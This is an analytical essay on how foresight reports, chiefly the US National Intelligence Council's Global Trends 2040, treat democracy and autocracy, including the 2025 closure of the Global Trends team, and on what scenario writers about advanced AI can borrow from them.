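# Democracy and autocracy in general geopolitical foresight, and their use in scenarios for advanced AI

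## Foresight exercises, scenarios and regime type

A foresight exercise is an organised study of several possible long-term futures, usually for a government or another large organisation. Geopolitical exercises deal with power, trade, war and alliances among states. They commonly describe futures in which democracy revives, decays, or survives inside a bloc of like-minded countries. A prominent example is Global Trends, a series of public reports in which the US National Intelligence Council looked about twenty years ahead.

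People who write scenarios about advanced AI (AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, or close to it) also face the question of regime type, because it matters whether voters can remove the leaders of the countries that build such systems. These writers could adopt formats, categories and causal claims from the older foresight exercises instead of inventing new ones, though it is less clear whether they should.

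### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a date and a probability so that anyone can check it later. A scenario is an internally consistent account of one possible future, and its writer does not claim that it is the most likely one.

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* (2021) contains both checkable projections and scenarios. For example, it gives a, projected rise in Internet of Things devices from 10 billion in 2018 to 64 billion by 2025, which later readers can compare with an actual count. It also offers five scenarios for 2040 to widen readers' sense of what is possible, and states that they are "not intended to be predictions".

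The volume starts with what its authors are most confident about and ends with what they are least confident about. It first covers structural forces (demographics, environment, economics and technology), where they think data allow projections with reasonable confidence. It then covers what they call emerging dynamics within societies, within states and in the international system, which are less certain because they depend on human choices. Finally, it identifies several key uncertainties and combines them with the earlier material into five scenarios of about two pages each. The scenarios are written in the present tense, as if someone in 2040 were describing the world, so it is easy to quote a sentence from one and present it as something that US intelligence expects.

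No single event can refute a set of scenarios that have no probabilities attached. But scenarios usually contain causal claims, such as that heavy surveillance stifles innovation, and evidence can count for or against those claims whichever future occurs. Adding details makes a scenario more vivid but less probable, because all the details must be true together.

### Four roles for a political factor

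Democracy can be an axis, a driver, an outcome or an unstated constant in a set of scenarios, and a critic has to check different things in each case.

An axis is an uncertainty whose values distinguish the scenarios in a set. For example, a scenario builder might draw a grid with two axes: whether the leading AI states are democracies or autocracies, and whether one actor or many hold the technology. Each of the grid's four cells becomes a scenario. So far, the builder has claimed only that all four combinations could occur, and nothing about causes.

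A driver is a factor that causes later events in a scenario. In its summary of the 2040 report, the Federation of American Scientists (2021) singled out one optimistic scenario among mostly grim ones, a worldwide revival of democracy. In that scenario, technological innovation in open societies leads to economic growth, which the revival builds on. Openness is a driver in this scenario, so its builder should give some evidence that open societies do innovate more.

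The council treats democracy as an outcome that other trends affect. It expects a growing gap between what the public demands and what governments can deliver, and writes that this gap will raise tensions, make politics more volatile and threaten democracy. Judging this claim would require knowing how often democracies have failed under this kind of strain.

The remaining role of regime type, as an unstated constant, is easy to miss. In the council's Competitive Coexistence scenario, the United States and China trade heavily while competing over "governance models", among other things. This assumes that each country still has a model of its own in 2040. In its summary of the scenario, the council gives no reason why neither has changed in twenty years. A world that develops at an ordinary pace may not need one, but anyone who adapts the scenario to a world with advanced AI has to ask whether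 the AI would change either country's regime type.

### Regime type, state capacity and alliance

Regime type is the way in which a state's rulers gain, keep and lose power. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg that relies largely on ratings by country experts, sorts states into four classes:

- **Closed autocracy:** citizens have no multiparty elections in which to choose the chief executive or the legislature.
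- **Electoral autocracy:** multiparty elections take place, but they are not free and fair, or the government restricts speech and association so far that the opposition has no real chance.
- **Electoral democracy:** elections are free and fair, nearly all adults can vote, and citizens have the freedoms of speech and association that make the vote meaningful.
- **Liberal democracy:** in addition, courts and the legislature constrain the executive, and the law protects individual liberties.

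Scenario builders are most likely to leave out the two middle classes, electoral democracy and electoral autocracy. A country can slide from liberal democracy to electoral democracy and then to electoral autocracy without ever cancelling an election. Political scientists call such a gradual decline democratic erosion, and scenarios that classify countries only as "democracies" or "autocracies" cannot show most of it.

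Regime type is often conflated with two other properties of states, state capacity and alliance with the United States. State capacity is a government's ability to collect taxes, enforce its laws and carry out its programmes. Singapore has high state capacity, though V-Dem classifies it as an electoral autocracy, while many electoral democracies have little. Alliance with the United States is also distinct from regime type. Portugal was a founding member of NATO in 1949 under the dictatorship of António Salazar, while India held competitive elections through most of the Cold War and stayed outside the American alliance system.

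*Global Trends 2040* does not always separate regime type from alliances or wealth. Its first scenario describes a revival of "open democracies led by the United States and its allies", which joins regime type to alliance. In a bleaker scenario, A World Adrift, the countries that suffer slow growth and political paralysis are the members of the OECD. These are mostly rich democracies, so wealth and regime type are hard to tell apart. Elsewhere, the report says that the most effective states will probably be those that can build consensus and trust and draw on nonstate actors to complement state capacity. That passage does not mention regime type.

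Confusing regime type with wealth, administrative capacity or alliances can lead to wrong forecasts about AI. The claim that democracies will lead in AI could be true because free debate helps research, because the democracies in question happen to be rich and well administered, or because the United States and its allies control much of the supply of advanced chips. If the United States stopped being a liberal democracy but kept its companies, officials and allies, its lead should shrink under the first explanation but need not under the other two.

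### The Global Trends series

The National Intelligence Council is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which Congress created after the attacks of September 2001 to coordinate US spy agencies. The council's main product is the National Intelligence Estimate. Griffin's *Estimating the estimators*, a newsletter article on the council's history and prospects, describes how the council's senior officers condense a confusing range of agency views and sources into these estimates.

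By contrast, the Strategic Futures Group, a team within the council, produced Global Trends for publication. The series began in 1997, and a new edition usually appeared every four years, early in a presidential term, so that an incoming administration could use it to draft its national security strategy. The seventh edition, *Global Trends 2040*, is dated March 2021, but the council released it on 8 April, according to World Politics Review's *The U.S. Intelligence Community's Harrowing Take on Our Possible Futures*. The edition's five scenarios are the democratic revival, a directionless world, a US–China trading truce, a world of closed blocs, and a global coalition that forms after a food catastrophe.

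The group consulted academics, high school students in Washington, civil society organisations in Africa and business leaders in Asia. The National Intelligence Council's *GT2040 Acknowledgements* also credits the RAND Corporation, the Brookings Institution and the Pardee Center for International Futures, along with contractors who ran simulations, scenario exercises and workshops on the key uncertainties. The report therefore draws on much of the foresight profession, which is a reason to take it seriously but also not to count its agreement with those institutions as independent confirmation.

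Global Trends 2040 (National Intelligence Council, 2021) carries less official weight than its cover suggests. Its foreword states that the text "does not represent the official, coordinated view of the US Intelligence Community". In intelligence work, a text is coordinated when the agencies have reviewed it and either agreed to it or recorded their dissent. The report also describes the Global Trends series as more speculative than most intelligence assessments. An AI scenario that cites one of the report's five stories as "the intelligence community's forecast" therefore wrongly attributes it to the whole community and mistakes it for a forecast.

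### The closure of 2025 and the dispute about it

An eighth edition was due in 2025, and a draft existed. On 20 August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced a reorganisation called "ODNI 2.0", which ODNI (2025) said would cut the office by more than 40% and end the politicisation of intelligence. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* reported that Gabbard told staff in a letter that day that the Strategic Futures Group would be eliminated.

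ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the reorganisation gives the reasons. It states that the group had neglected its purpose and that "elements of the Intelligence Community's deep state" had used it to push a partisan agenda. It adds that Gabbard's team reviewed the draft and found that it broke professional standards of analytic tradecraft in order to spread a political agenda opposed to all of the President's national security priorities. A directive has bound all the agencies to such standards since the 2000s, including a shared vocabulary for probabilities, but the *Fact Sheet* doesn't identify any rule that the draft broke or any passage that broke one.

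Critics see the decision as suppression. The National Interest column *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* argues that hardly any intelligence product is further from current policy debates than Global Trends, because it looks fifteen to twenty years ahead and identifies problems without proposing solutions. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* relays a denial from the New York Times by Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, that the reports had pursued a political agenda. It also includes former officials' explanation that the report's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels.

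Some later evidence fits that explanation. Sikorsky (2026), in *US Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change*, points out that the annual public threat assessment omitted climate change in 2025 and 2026, although the 2019 edition, from Trump's first term, had warned of it at length. Gabbard had also already dismissed the council's chair and vice chair in May 2025, after the council found that Venezuela's government was most likely not directing the gang Tren de Aragua, a finding that undercut the administration's legal case for deportations.

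All this is circumstantial, because the critics argue from earlier editions and the administration's conduct elsewhere. The 2025 draft could still have been poor. But part of the office's own case is not evidence of bad tradecraft, since a sound analysis may well run counter to a president's priorities. Only the draft could settle the matter, and it does not appear to have leaked, so its content on democracy or AI remains unknown.

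No successor seems to have appeared by early October 2026. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) has a section on AI, but it covers threats "primarily during the next year" and cannot replace a twenty-year study. The council has also shrunk. Gabbard left office in June 2026, and Bill Pulte, a mortgage regulator whom Trump made acting director, continued the cuts. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* (2026), about twenty of the council's staff had left or lost their posts by late June, including senior officers for Russia, China and Europe. In *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (2026), a sharply critical commentary, Curlee and Feinberg count at least 21 dismissals of career staff and consider the council all but liquidated. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence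 Committee, rejected talk of mass firings at ODNI. He said about 45 or 50 career officers were returning to their home agencies and called this a step in the right direction.

The Senate confirmed a permanent director, Jay Clayton, at the end of July. A later government could revive the series, but it would have to rebuild the team first. On the old four-year schedule, the next edition would be due in 2029.

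Global Trends dates from early 2021. In its opening themes, AI is a source of productivity that may help countries deliver more public services, reduce their debt and pay some of the costs of an ageing population. Advanced AI in the sense used here would have much wider effects. A scenario builder can still copy the report's short present-tense sketches, or its separation of projections from scenarios, at little risk, but its causal claims may not hold for advanced AI. In the scenario of democratic revival, for example, years of social control and monitoring in China and Russia have stifled innovation. The obvious way for this to happen is through people, such as researchers who keep quiet or entrepreneurs who emigrate, and it is not clear that the same thing would happen if AI systems did most of the research.

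## Reading the role of democracy in Global Trends 2040

*Global Trends 2040* contains two accounts of democracy's future that are hard to reconcile. In its chapter on states, the council sees a high risk that democracies will keep eroding for at least another decade, but in the first of its five scenarios, democracies are thriving by 2040. Reusing this material for AI scenarios requires knowing which political claims belong to which account and what the council thinks causes what. This is difficult because the council never collects those claims in one place.

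A reader can work out the role of democracy in Global Trends 2040 by hand. The reader first identifies what distinguishes the scenarios and notes what happens to democracies and autocracies in each one, and why. The reader then splits the most important story into single causal steps and checks those steps against the report's trend chapters and the studies behind them.

### What separates the five scenarios

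The National Intelligence Council's *Scenarios for 2040*, a two-page introduction, names three questions that helped shape the scenarios: how severe the coming global challenges are, how states and nonstate actors engage with the world, and what states prioritise. None of these concerns how rulers gain or lose power, so regime type is not an axis.

The introduction does not match answers to scenarios, but most of the matches are easy to infer. Severity matters most in telling the scenarios apart. Global problems worsen gradually in Renaissance of Democracies, A World Adrift and Competitive Coexistence, and the rivalry between the United States and China dominates all three. Separate Silos and Tragedy and Mobilization begin with severe shocks that make the rivalry less central. The questions about engagement and priorities then distinguish, for instance, the closed blocs of Separate Silos,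 whose members put self-sufficiency first, from the global coalition of Tragedy and Mobilization, which puts food and climate first.

The United States is a democracy and China an autocracy in both Renaissance of Democracies and A World Adrift. The two scenarios differ in how well each system performs, so they are not opposite ends of an axis from strong to weak democracy. The council describes no change of regime in either country in any of the five scenarios, with the possible exception of Separate Silos, where unnamed states combine democratic and authoritarian elements. The scenarios are therefore of little use for working out what would follow if either country changed its political system.

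| Scenario | Democracies | Autocracies | Main causes | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance of Democracies | Lead in technology and regain public trust; large emerging countries join them | China and Russia stagnate and become more aggressive | Shared research brings a boom; repression drives talent away | One of several technologies behind the boom |
| A World Adrift | Slow growth, polarisation and deadlock | China adapts and becomes the largest economy by 2030 | Debt, ageing and climate costs; factions block action in democracies, central direction works in China | Not named |
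| Competitive Coexistence | Prosper after market reforms | China prospers under state direction | Both sides decide that they need trade | Not named |
| Separate Silos | Many states mix in authoritarian elements and increase surveillance | China and Iran strengthen their internet barriers | Trade disputes, job losses and security threats break up globalisation | Helps to make some blocs economically viable |
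| Tragedy and Mobilization | Green parties win elections, first in Europe | The Chinese Communist Party joins the European effort; Russia, Iran and some Gulf states face unrest | Global famine and a mass movement | Not named |

### The causal chain in Renaissance of Democracies

The democratic revival is the scenario in which regime type does the most. The National Intelligence Council's *Renaissance of Democracies* tells it as a history written in 2040, and the history breaks down into five links:

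1. The success of the COVID-19 vaccines draws attention to science. Research institutes, government agencies, companies and NGOs in OECD countries share more information and coordinate their work on AI, biotechnology and other technologies, and over ten years they make a series of breakthroughs.
2. The breakthroughs raise productivity and set off an economic boom.
3. Growth and new technology give democratic governments more capacity, so they deliver better services and security.
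4. With more resources, these governments also fight corruption and become more transparent and accountable. Public trust returns and social divisions ease.
5. Emerging countries conclude that democracies cope better with global challenges. Brazil, Indonesia, India and Nigeria "fully embrace transparent democracy", partly because China has broken its promises to them.

Regime type matters a lot in the first link and much less in the next two. A boom raises productivity and tax revenue under any government, and a capable autocracy can also spend the money on hospitals and police. The fourth link depends on leaders who have just received a windfall choosing to expose corruption, perhaps including their own, and the council does not explain why they would. The fifth link does not really follow from the fourth, since technological success impresses foreign governments even if democracies have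 not restored trust at home.

The scenario's case for democracy rests mostly on the claim that open societies innovate more. In the scenario, open societies have a culture of collaboration, while China and Russia fail to cultivate talent and investment, and their leading scientists and entrepreneurs seek asylum in the United States and Europe. A later section considers whether the claim is true of AI research.

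The contrast is weaker than it looks because the council gives China and Russia several other handicaps. China has an ageing population, high debt and an inefficient state-directed economy. It is stuck at middle income by 2029, years before the mid-2030s, when the council describes the United States and its allies as established leaders in AI and other technologies. Russia has a stagnating workforce, dependence on energy exports and infighting after Putin. Ageing and debt can also afflict democracies. If the scenario came true, an observer in 2040 could not tell whether repression had held China back or demography would have done so anyway.

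Each added link also makes the story less probable. If each of the five links had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, the chance of the whole chain holding would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. This figure would apply only to this story, because democracy could also recover in other ways, for example if voters tired of illiberal leaders.

The National Intelligence Council published *Renaissance of Democracies* in two versions with slightly different wording. In the official PDF, a crackdown on Hong Kong in 2022 begins a decade of "even greater digital repression". The web version omits "digital" and adds that the crackdown limited freedom of action as well as expression. The difference matters for a scenario about AI because, in the PDF, the repression that later stifles technology is carried out with technology.

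### Why central direction helps China in A World Adrift

Repression has nearly the opposite effect in the National Intelligence Council's *A World Adrift*. The scenario begins with the same vaccines, but a slow rollout prolongs the pandemic. By the late 2020s, debt, ageing populations and repeated climate disasters leave governments with less money for education, infrastructure and research. Social media polarises societies, and rival opposition movements cannot agree on what they want. Policy swings wildly or stalls, especially in democracies, and the uncertainty discourages investment. North America and Europe enter a long period of slow growth.

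China has many of the same problems but copes better. The council attributes this to stronger social cohesion and trust, agile direction from the centre, a proven ability to deliver jobs and services, and a political system that represses competing voices. China builds a great sea wall at Shanghai, and by 2035 it has forced Taiwan's government into talks on unification.

Both scenarios can be right about repression if they concern different tasks. Building a sea wall takes money, land and the power to overrule objectors, but no new discoveries. A breakthrough in biotechnology takes people who are free to pursue odd ideas and want to stay in the country. The report's trend chapters support this reading. The National Intelligence Council's *Emerging Dynamics* states that some centralised regimes have responded faster and more flexibly to new challenges, but that authoritarian governments have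 historically lacked innovation because they misallocate resources. The council's *Technology* describes a similar trade-off, in which state-led economies may be better at concentrating resources, including data, but worse at providing an open and competitive environment.

On this reading, which of the two scenarios occurs depends on whether useful new technology arrives. In Renaissance of Democracies it does, and the societies that are good at discovery win. In A World Adrift, technology "fails to provide solutions", and a state that is good at carrying out known projects has the advantage. An adaptation of these scenarios to advanced AI should therefore consider whether AI would help more with discovery or with carrying out known projects, and whom it would help.

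Global Trends 2040 also gives two different reasons why autocracies fall behind: talented people leave in the renaissance scenario, and officials put money in the wrong places in the trend chapter. Any use of the report needs to specify which mechanism it assumes, because better planning software might reduce misallocation but do nothing about emigration.

### Democracy in the other three scenarios

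The full text of the National Intelligence Council's *Competitive Coexistence* scenario partly explains why neither the United States nor China changes its system. OECD countries return to market-driven policies in the late 2020s and agree on a common programme at a G7 meeting in 2031. China rejects their model but wants growth and trade, and the two sides agree to protect their most vital shared economic interests. Each side leads a rival "community of common values", China's based on state direction and surveillance and the other on private enterprise and personal freedom. The competition makes people rally behind their own leaders, which eases divisions in both camps and so stabilises whichever regime a country already has.

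Competitive Coexistence also conflicts with the renaissance scenario on economics. State direction traps China at middle income in the renaissance scenario but is compatible with lasting prosperity in Competitive Coexistence. Trade with the democracies may explain the difference, though the council does not say so. A former chair of the council, writing for the consulting firm SMA, thought the most likely outcome was closest to Competitive Coexistence, with looser groups of countries around the two powers, fluid membership and a good deal of hedging.

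In the National Intelligence Council's *Separate Silos* scenario, job losses, trade disputes, terrorism and health threats lead governments to raise barriers in the early 2030s. Economic and security blocs form around the United States, China, the EU, Russia and India. To keep order at home, states adopt mixed political models with more surveillance and potentially more repression, and many turn to exclusionary nationalism. By 2040 only the United States and a few close allies keep even "the semblance of an open Internet". The council does not say which states adopt mixed models or what political systems they had before. Because it lists only changes towards more control, the most likely reading is that democracies slide into V-Dem's two middle classes.

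Separate Silos helps distinguish two meanings of "open": free at home and able to attract foreign talent. Open societies in the renaissance are both. In Separate Silos, innovation declines because countries can no longer attract people from around the world or keep up international collaboration, and nothing suggests that the freer blocs escape this. A democracy that closed its borders to scientists could lose much of the advantage that the renaissance attributes to democracy.

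In the National Intelligence Council's scenario *Tragedy and Mobilization*, harvests fail and fisheries collapse. Famine and unrest bring down leaders and regimes, though the council does not say which regimes or what replaces them. A movement of younger people then forces governments to act. In Europe it does so through elections, which Green parties sweep between 2034 and 2036. In China, the Communist Party joins the EU's aid effort, hoping to calm its cities, and presents the effort as a patriotic mission. Australia, Canada and the United States follow more slowly as environmental parties win votes. The democracies and China adopt similar policies because their rulers fear what the public will do. The scenario assumes that even unelected rulers must worry about crowds. AI may challenge this assumption more than any other, and a later section tests it.

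### The forecast of erosion

Outside the scenarios, the National Intelligence Council sees a high risk that the erosion of democracy will continue "during at least the next decade and perhaps longer", in rich liberal democracies as well as newer ones. The underlying cause is the gap between what people expect and what governments provide. In 18 Latin American and Caribbean countries, for example, average satisfaction with democracy fell from 59% in 2010 to 40% in 2018.

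The immediate causes vary. In some Western democracies, distrust of established parties and anxiety about jobs, status and immigration have helped illiberal leaders into office, where they undermine courts, the press and civil liberties. Newer democracies often have weak administrations, high inequality, corruption and politically active armies. China and Russia also weaken democracies by sharing tools for digital repression and trying to discredit elections.

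The council cites V-Dem figures showing that in 2020, 34% of the world's people lived in countries where democratic governance was declining and 4% in countries that were becoming more democratic. A record share of people now lives in countries that are becoming more autocratic, according to SweDev's *V-Dem Democracy Report 2026*, a summary of V-Dem's latest edition. The council's forecast of democratic erosion has held so far, about halfway through the decade it covers.

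The council's most alarming figure, however, appears to be a mistake. It writes that an academic study of 75 democracies in substantial decline since 1994 found that 60 of them (80%) eventually became autocracies. The numbers match those in *A third wave of autocratization is here*, for which Lührmann and Lindberg collected episodes of autocratisation, meaning any marked loss of democratic qualities, from 1900 onwards. According to a summary in Democracy Chronicles, the study found 75 episodes since 1994 and, separately, found that 60 of the 75 democracies that had ever undergone autocratisation became autocracies. The council seems to have merged the two findings because both contain the number 75.

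A later count also makes the council's version implausible. In a policy brief for V-Dem, Lindberg counts 64 episodes of decline that began in democracies between 1994 and 2023, in 54 countries. His criteria may differ somewhat from the earlier study's, but his total is hard to reconcile with 75 declining democracies by the time the council wrote.

The correction matters to anyone who wants to use the 80% as a base rate. That figure covers the whole period since 1900, including the collapses between the world wars and the military coups of the Cold War, so it is a weaker guide to the slow erosion that is common today. In the more recent cases in Lindberg's brief, 13 of the 28 countries that were democracies when their current decline began, or about 46%, had ceased to be democracies by 2023. That share could still rise, because the other 15 declines were unfinished.

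### The weaknesses of autocracies

The council also considers autocracies vulnerable. It expects many of them to adapt less well than democracies, which makes a sudden and violent change of government more likely, even after years of apparent calm. It cites corruption, dependence on commodities and the concentration of power in one person as weaknesses. Protests toppled ten authoritarian regimes between 2010 and 2017, and elections, often held in response to mass protests, removed another 19.

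The National Intelligence Council worries most about personalist regimes, in which one person or a small group holds power. They tend to be the most corrupt and erratic, the least likely to plan for succession and the most likely to start wars. Their share of all dictatorships rose from 23% in 1988 to 40% in 2016, and the council sees China and Saudi Arabia moving toward personalist rule. The same percentages appear in congressional testimony published by CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank. The witness had produced them with the political scientists Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright. The council thanks CNAS among the institutions that did research for Global Trends 2040, so the two sources are not independent.

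The percentage of dictatorships that are personalist can rise because more strongmen seize power or because other kinds of dictatorship, such as military juntas and one-party states, disappear. Distinguishing these causes requires the absolute numbers.

The scenarios show very little of this weakness. The council mentions elite infighting in Russia after Putin, and famine topples some unnamed regimes, but China does not go through a succession struggle in any of the five scenarios. This omission is surprising over a twenty-year period, since the council itself describes China as moving towards personalist rule.

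### Whether the renaissance fits the trend

The renaissance and the forecast of erosion can, in principle, both be true. The council calls continued erosion a high risk, which does not rule out other outcomes, and adds that the decline may be "a bad patch in a long cycle" in which democracy has advanced overall during the past century. The timing is also possible, since a decade of erosion from 2021 would end around 2031, roughly when the scenario's ten years of breakthroughs are complete, and the political recovery could follow in the 2030s.

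But if openness makes democracies innovative, a decade of declining freedom of expression and judicial independence should weaken their research during the same years in which the scenario requires breakthroughs. The scenario is still plausible if science depends mainly on funding, immigration and exchange among laboratories, and these continue while courts and the press become less free. In that case, though, the advantage comes from something narrower than democracy, and some autocracies might be able to copy it.

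A boom led by AI might produce growth without restoring trust. In the trend chapter, the National Intelligence Council says the long-term legitimacy of democracies depends on two conditions: a fair and inclusive political process, and good results for the population. The renaissance scenario mainly supplies the results. Yet the council warns in the same chapter that unevenly distributed gains can feed discontent even when overall welfare improves. From 2000 to 2018, employment in OECD countries grew but split into high-wage and low-wage jobs, with little in between. In its key themes, the council also expects AI's benefits to be unevenly distributed within and between states.

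Growth also does not remove leaders who are undermining democracy. Lindberg's brief identifies elected leaders who deliberately dismantle democratic institutions as the main drivers of today's erosion. Voters may well reward such a leader for a boom that occurs during his term. The trend chapter allows for a similar effect in autocracies, where governments that deliver jobs and security may persuade their people that the system works. The renaissance scenario contains no election in which an illiberal leader loses, and someone rebuilding it would have to add one or explain what else makes such leaders stop.

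The final step has become harder to achieve since 2021. V-Dem now classifies two of the four countries that are supposed to embrace democracy fully, India and Indonesia, as autocracies, according to Democracy Without Borders' account of the 2026 edition. They would now have to change regime type, whereas the council's wording suggests that they only had to improve the democracies they had.

The renaissance scenario is still possible, but it departs from the council's own trend analysis and uses growth in place of several political events that it leaves out.

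### AI as one technology among several

In the technology chapter, the National Intelligence Council treats AI as important but not unique. It discusses AI alongside biotechnology and new materials and manufacturing, and expects the three to combine with other technologies in a "hyperconnected" world of sensors and networks. By 2040, the Council expects AI to improve healthcare, transport, education and crop yields, to eliminate some jobs and create others, and to work commonly in teams with people. Human workers and officials remain central to these large changes.

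The council defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a future system that may match or exceed human understanding and learning capacity. AGI appears mainly in a chart covering 1970 to 2060, where it follows narrow systems such as aeroplane autopilots, spam filters and autonomous vehicles. Beside AGI, the council notes that its "emergence and capability are unclear". Global Trends 2040 gives no date or probability for AGI and does not discuss how it would affect elections, armies or the balance of power.

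Runaway AI appears elsewhere in the chapter, in a list of existential risks with engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. The council considers such events improbable, hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for, and recommends identifying them early. But none of the five scenarios includes runaway AI. In the two that contain radical change, the change comes from the collapse of globalisation in one and famine in the other.

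Of the scenarios, only Renaissance of Democracies and Separate Silos mention AI, each time in a list. Both are technology-agnostic, meaning that their political logic would be unchanged if one important technology were replaced by another. If biotechnology replaced AI in Renaissance of Democracies, breakthroughs would still bring growth that pays for services, and other countries would still imitate the winners. In Separate Silos, cheaper energy and 3D printing could keep the blocs viable without AI.

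According to the technology chapter, authoritarian governments will probably use more data to monitor and even control their populations, and synthetic media could destabilise societies on a scale far beyond current disinformation. According to the trend chapter, cheaper surveillance has already made some authoritarian regimes more durable, although the same technologies help people to evade controls and organise. In the "Renaissance of Democracies" scenario, education and detection tools largely solve the problem of synthetic media, but Global Trends 2040 does not explain why detection would stay ahead of forgery.

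Companies raise a similar difficulty. The renaissance scenario depends on public–private partnerships, but the technology chapter warns that the interests of companies and nations do not naturally align, and that some large technology firms rival or surpass states in resources and influence. None of the scenarios shows such a firm becoming a political power that an elected government cannot control.

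The chapter also raises the possibility that competition over talent, knowledge and markets will produce new technological leaders or "hegemonies" in the 2030s. But in none of the scenarios does one state or company gain a decisive lead through AI. In Renaissance of Democracies, democracies lead in AI and several other technologies, but China and Russia remain strategic military powers. In A World Adrift, China leads without dominating the world. An AI scenario builder would therefore have to write a scenario with a decisive lead from scratch.

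## Choosing a source: other foresight exercises and their record

A scenario builder who finds too little about AI or changes of regime in *Global Trends 2040* can turn to other foresight exercises. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024), now in its seventh edition, looks ahead to 2055. The OECD's *Global Scenarios 2035* (2021) covers international cooperation and the OECD's role in it. The European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS), a network of nine EU institutions and bodies that reports before each new term of the EU's leadership, published *Global Trends to 2040* in 2024. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has studied the future of democracy in the EU and how AI may affect it.

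None of the four simply sorts its futures into democratic and autocratic ones, but regime type has a different role in each.

| Exercise | What separates the futures | Role of regime type | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence | Whether states hold most of the power; whether actors cooperate or compete | Driver in two of five pathways | One of many background trends |
| OECD | Which common assumption about the world fails | Open uncertainty; outcome in one scenario | General AI arrives in one scenario; an arms race towards it in another |
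| ESPAS | No scenarios, only trends and uncertainties | Mainly an outcome | May help or harm democracy |
| Joint Research Centre | Who gains power over public decisions | Outcome, and close to an axis | Driver |

### Democracy as a cause and as a result

The UK ministry comes closest to treating democracy as a cause of geopolitical change. In its second pathway, the present international order survives, led by a resurgent United States. A major reason is the "power of attraction" of open and democratic societies, and a worldwide desire for market access, shared technology and free information. In the third pathway, Western democracies struggle to maintain prosperity and social cohesion while China solves its domestic problems and builds a Eurasian bloc that grows into a new world order.

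In the second pathway, democracies win followers partly because they are democracies. In the third, China also gains soft power, but it draws countries in through economic coercion and dependence, and the ministry expects the resulting world to be transactional and neutral about values. Anyone who borrows both pathways therefore also adopts the view that democracy appeals to foreigners as a system and autocracy mostly does not.

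The ministry gives each pathway a list of watchpoints, observable signs that the world is moving that way. The watchpoints for the second pathway include more students attending universities in democratic countries, and authoritarian states failing to attract non-aligned countries to their parallel institutions. Those for the third include an American retreat from international institutions. The United States' withdrawal from the World Health Organization, which took effect in January 2026, fits this last sign. None of the watchpoints for the five pathways measures how many countries become more or less democratic, so an observer could see most signs of the second pathway while democracy eroded inside several NATO members.

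The OECD's *Global Scenarios 2035* lists as an open question whether more democratic or more authoritarian regimes will cope better with social problems and emergencies, but none of its three scenarios is based on that question. In Multitrack World, countries form separate clusters, each with its own digital ecosystem. In Virtual Worlds, most human experience moves into virtual reality. In Vulnerable World, humanity faces existential threats that only near-perfect cooperation could contain. An annex compares the scenarios under twelve headings, from migration to energy, none of which concerns how rulers gain or lose power.

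Democracy appears in that comparison once, as an outcome. In Vulnerable World, innovation-led growth worsens inequality, which hinders political debate so badly that democratic government may no longer be viable. The National Intelligence Council's renaissance scenario begins with the same kind of growth but ends with restored trust. The outcomes must differ because of who receives the gains, so anyone who adapts either scenario to AI has to state how the income from AI is distributed.

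The OECD also goes further on AI than the council did. In Vulnerable World, competition for supremacy has hastened the arrival of general AI by 2035 and prevented enforceable standards on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend). In Multitrack World, an accelerating arms race carries a high risk that someone will develop general AI without sufficient safeguards. But the OECD does not describe how general AI affects governments, democratic or otherwise.

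ESPAS is more useful on how democracies fail. Its report gives some of the same causes as the council's trend chapter, such as inequality and worries about immigration, and adds governments' use of spyware against journalists. It also names two ways an established democracy could end: an unconstitutional change of government, and a slide into autocracy under an unchanged constitution. ESPAS thinks an unconstitutional change in a core EU ally, or even in a member state, "may be a remote possibility", but wants leaders to consider it anyway.

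A later paper, ESPAS's *What future for democracy in Europe?*, explains the causes of democratic erosion step by step, using a model from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Conditions such as inequality or a polluted information environment give political actors an opening, but democracy erodes only if some of them have both the will and the capacity to exploit it. Erosion can then follow several pathways, most of which pass through the election of anti-democratic candidates, the polarisation of society, or executive aggrandisement, in which an elected leader weakens the checks on their power one by one. These three reinforce one another. An AI scenario that goes straight from mass unemployment to dictatorship leaves out the political actors who exploit the unemployment.

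The paper also treats democracy as a cause, since it credits the rule of law with promoting innovation and investment. But according to the paper, the poorest results often come from regimes between democracy and autocracy, which also run the highest risk of civil war. If so, a country that slides halfway towards autocracy may do worse than either a full democracy or a full autocracy.

The Joint Research Centre's study comes closest to providing an axis. Its four scenarios are AI-Facilitated Direct Democracy, Citizen Pushback, Technocratic Government Overreach and Big Tech Power Grab, and their titles present citizens, officials and technology companies as rival holders of power. EU Policy Lab's *Democracy under pressure* (2026) describes work on the same study with some 90 experts. Big Tech Power Grab covers a possibility missing from *Global Trends 2040*, where no company escapes the control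 of an elected government. The study covers only the EU, so anyone building scenarios from it would have to add the rivalry between states from another source.

The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, a set of background stories used in climate research, focus more on how well institutions work than on how rulers come to power. A later section discusses them as a possible model for AI scenarios.

### What earlier editions expected of democracy

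In 2012, foresight teams on both sides of the Atlantic expected rising incomes to help democracy. ESPAS wrote in a later paper that it had thought the "universal spread of human rights and democracy" likely in its first report, because of a growing global middle class, better access to education and the digital revolution.

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2030* (2012) applied similar reasoning to China. The council expected Chinese income per person, adjusted for purchasing power, to pass $15,000 within about five years. It said this level often triggers democratisation, especially in a country with high levels of education and a mature age structure. The council thought a democratising China might become more nationalistic at first, but that a successful transition could put pressure on other authoritarian governments.

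According to World Bank figures, China passed $15,000 per person in the second half of the 2010s. In March 2018, its legislature abolished the two-term limit for presidents. V-Dem still classifies the country as a closed autocracy.

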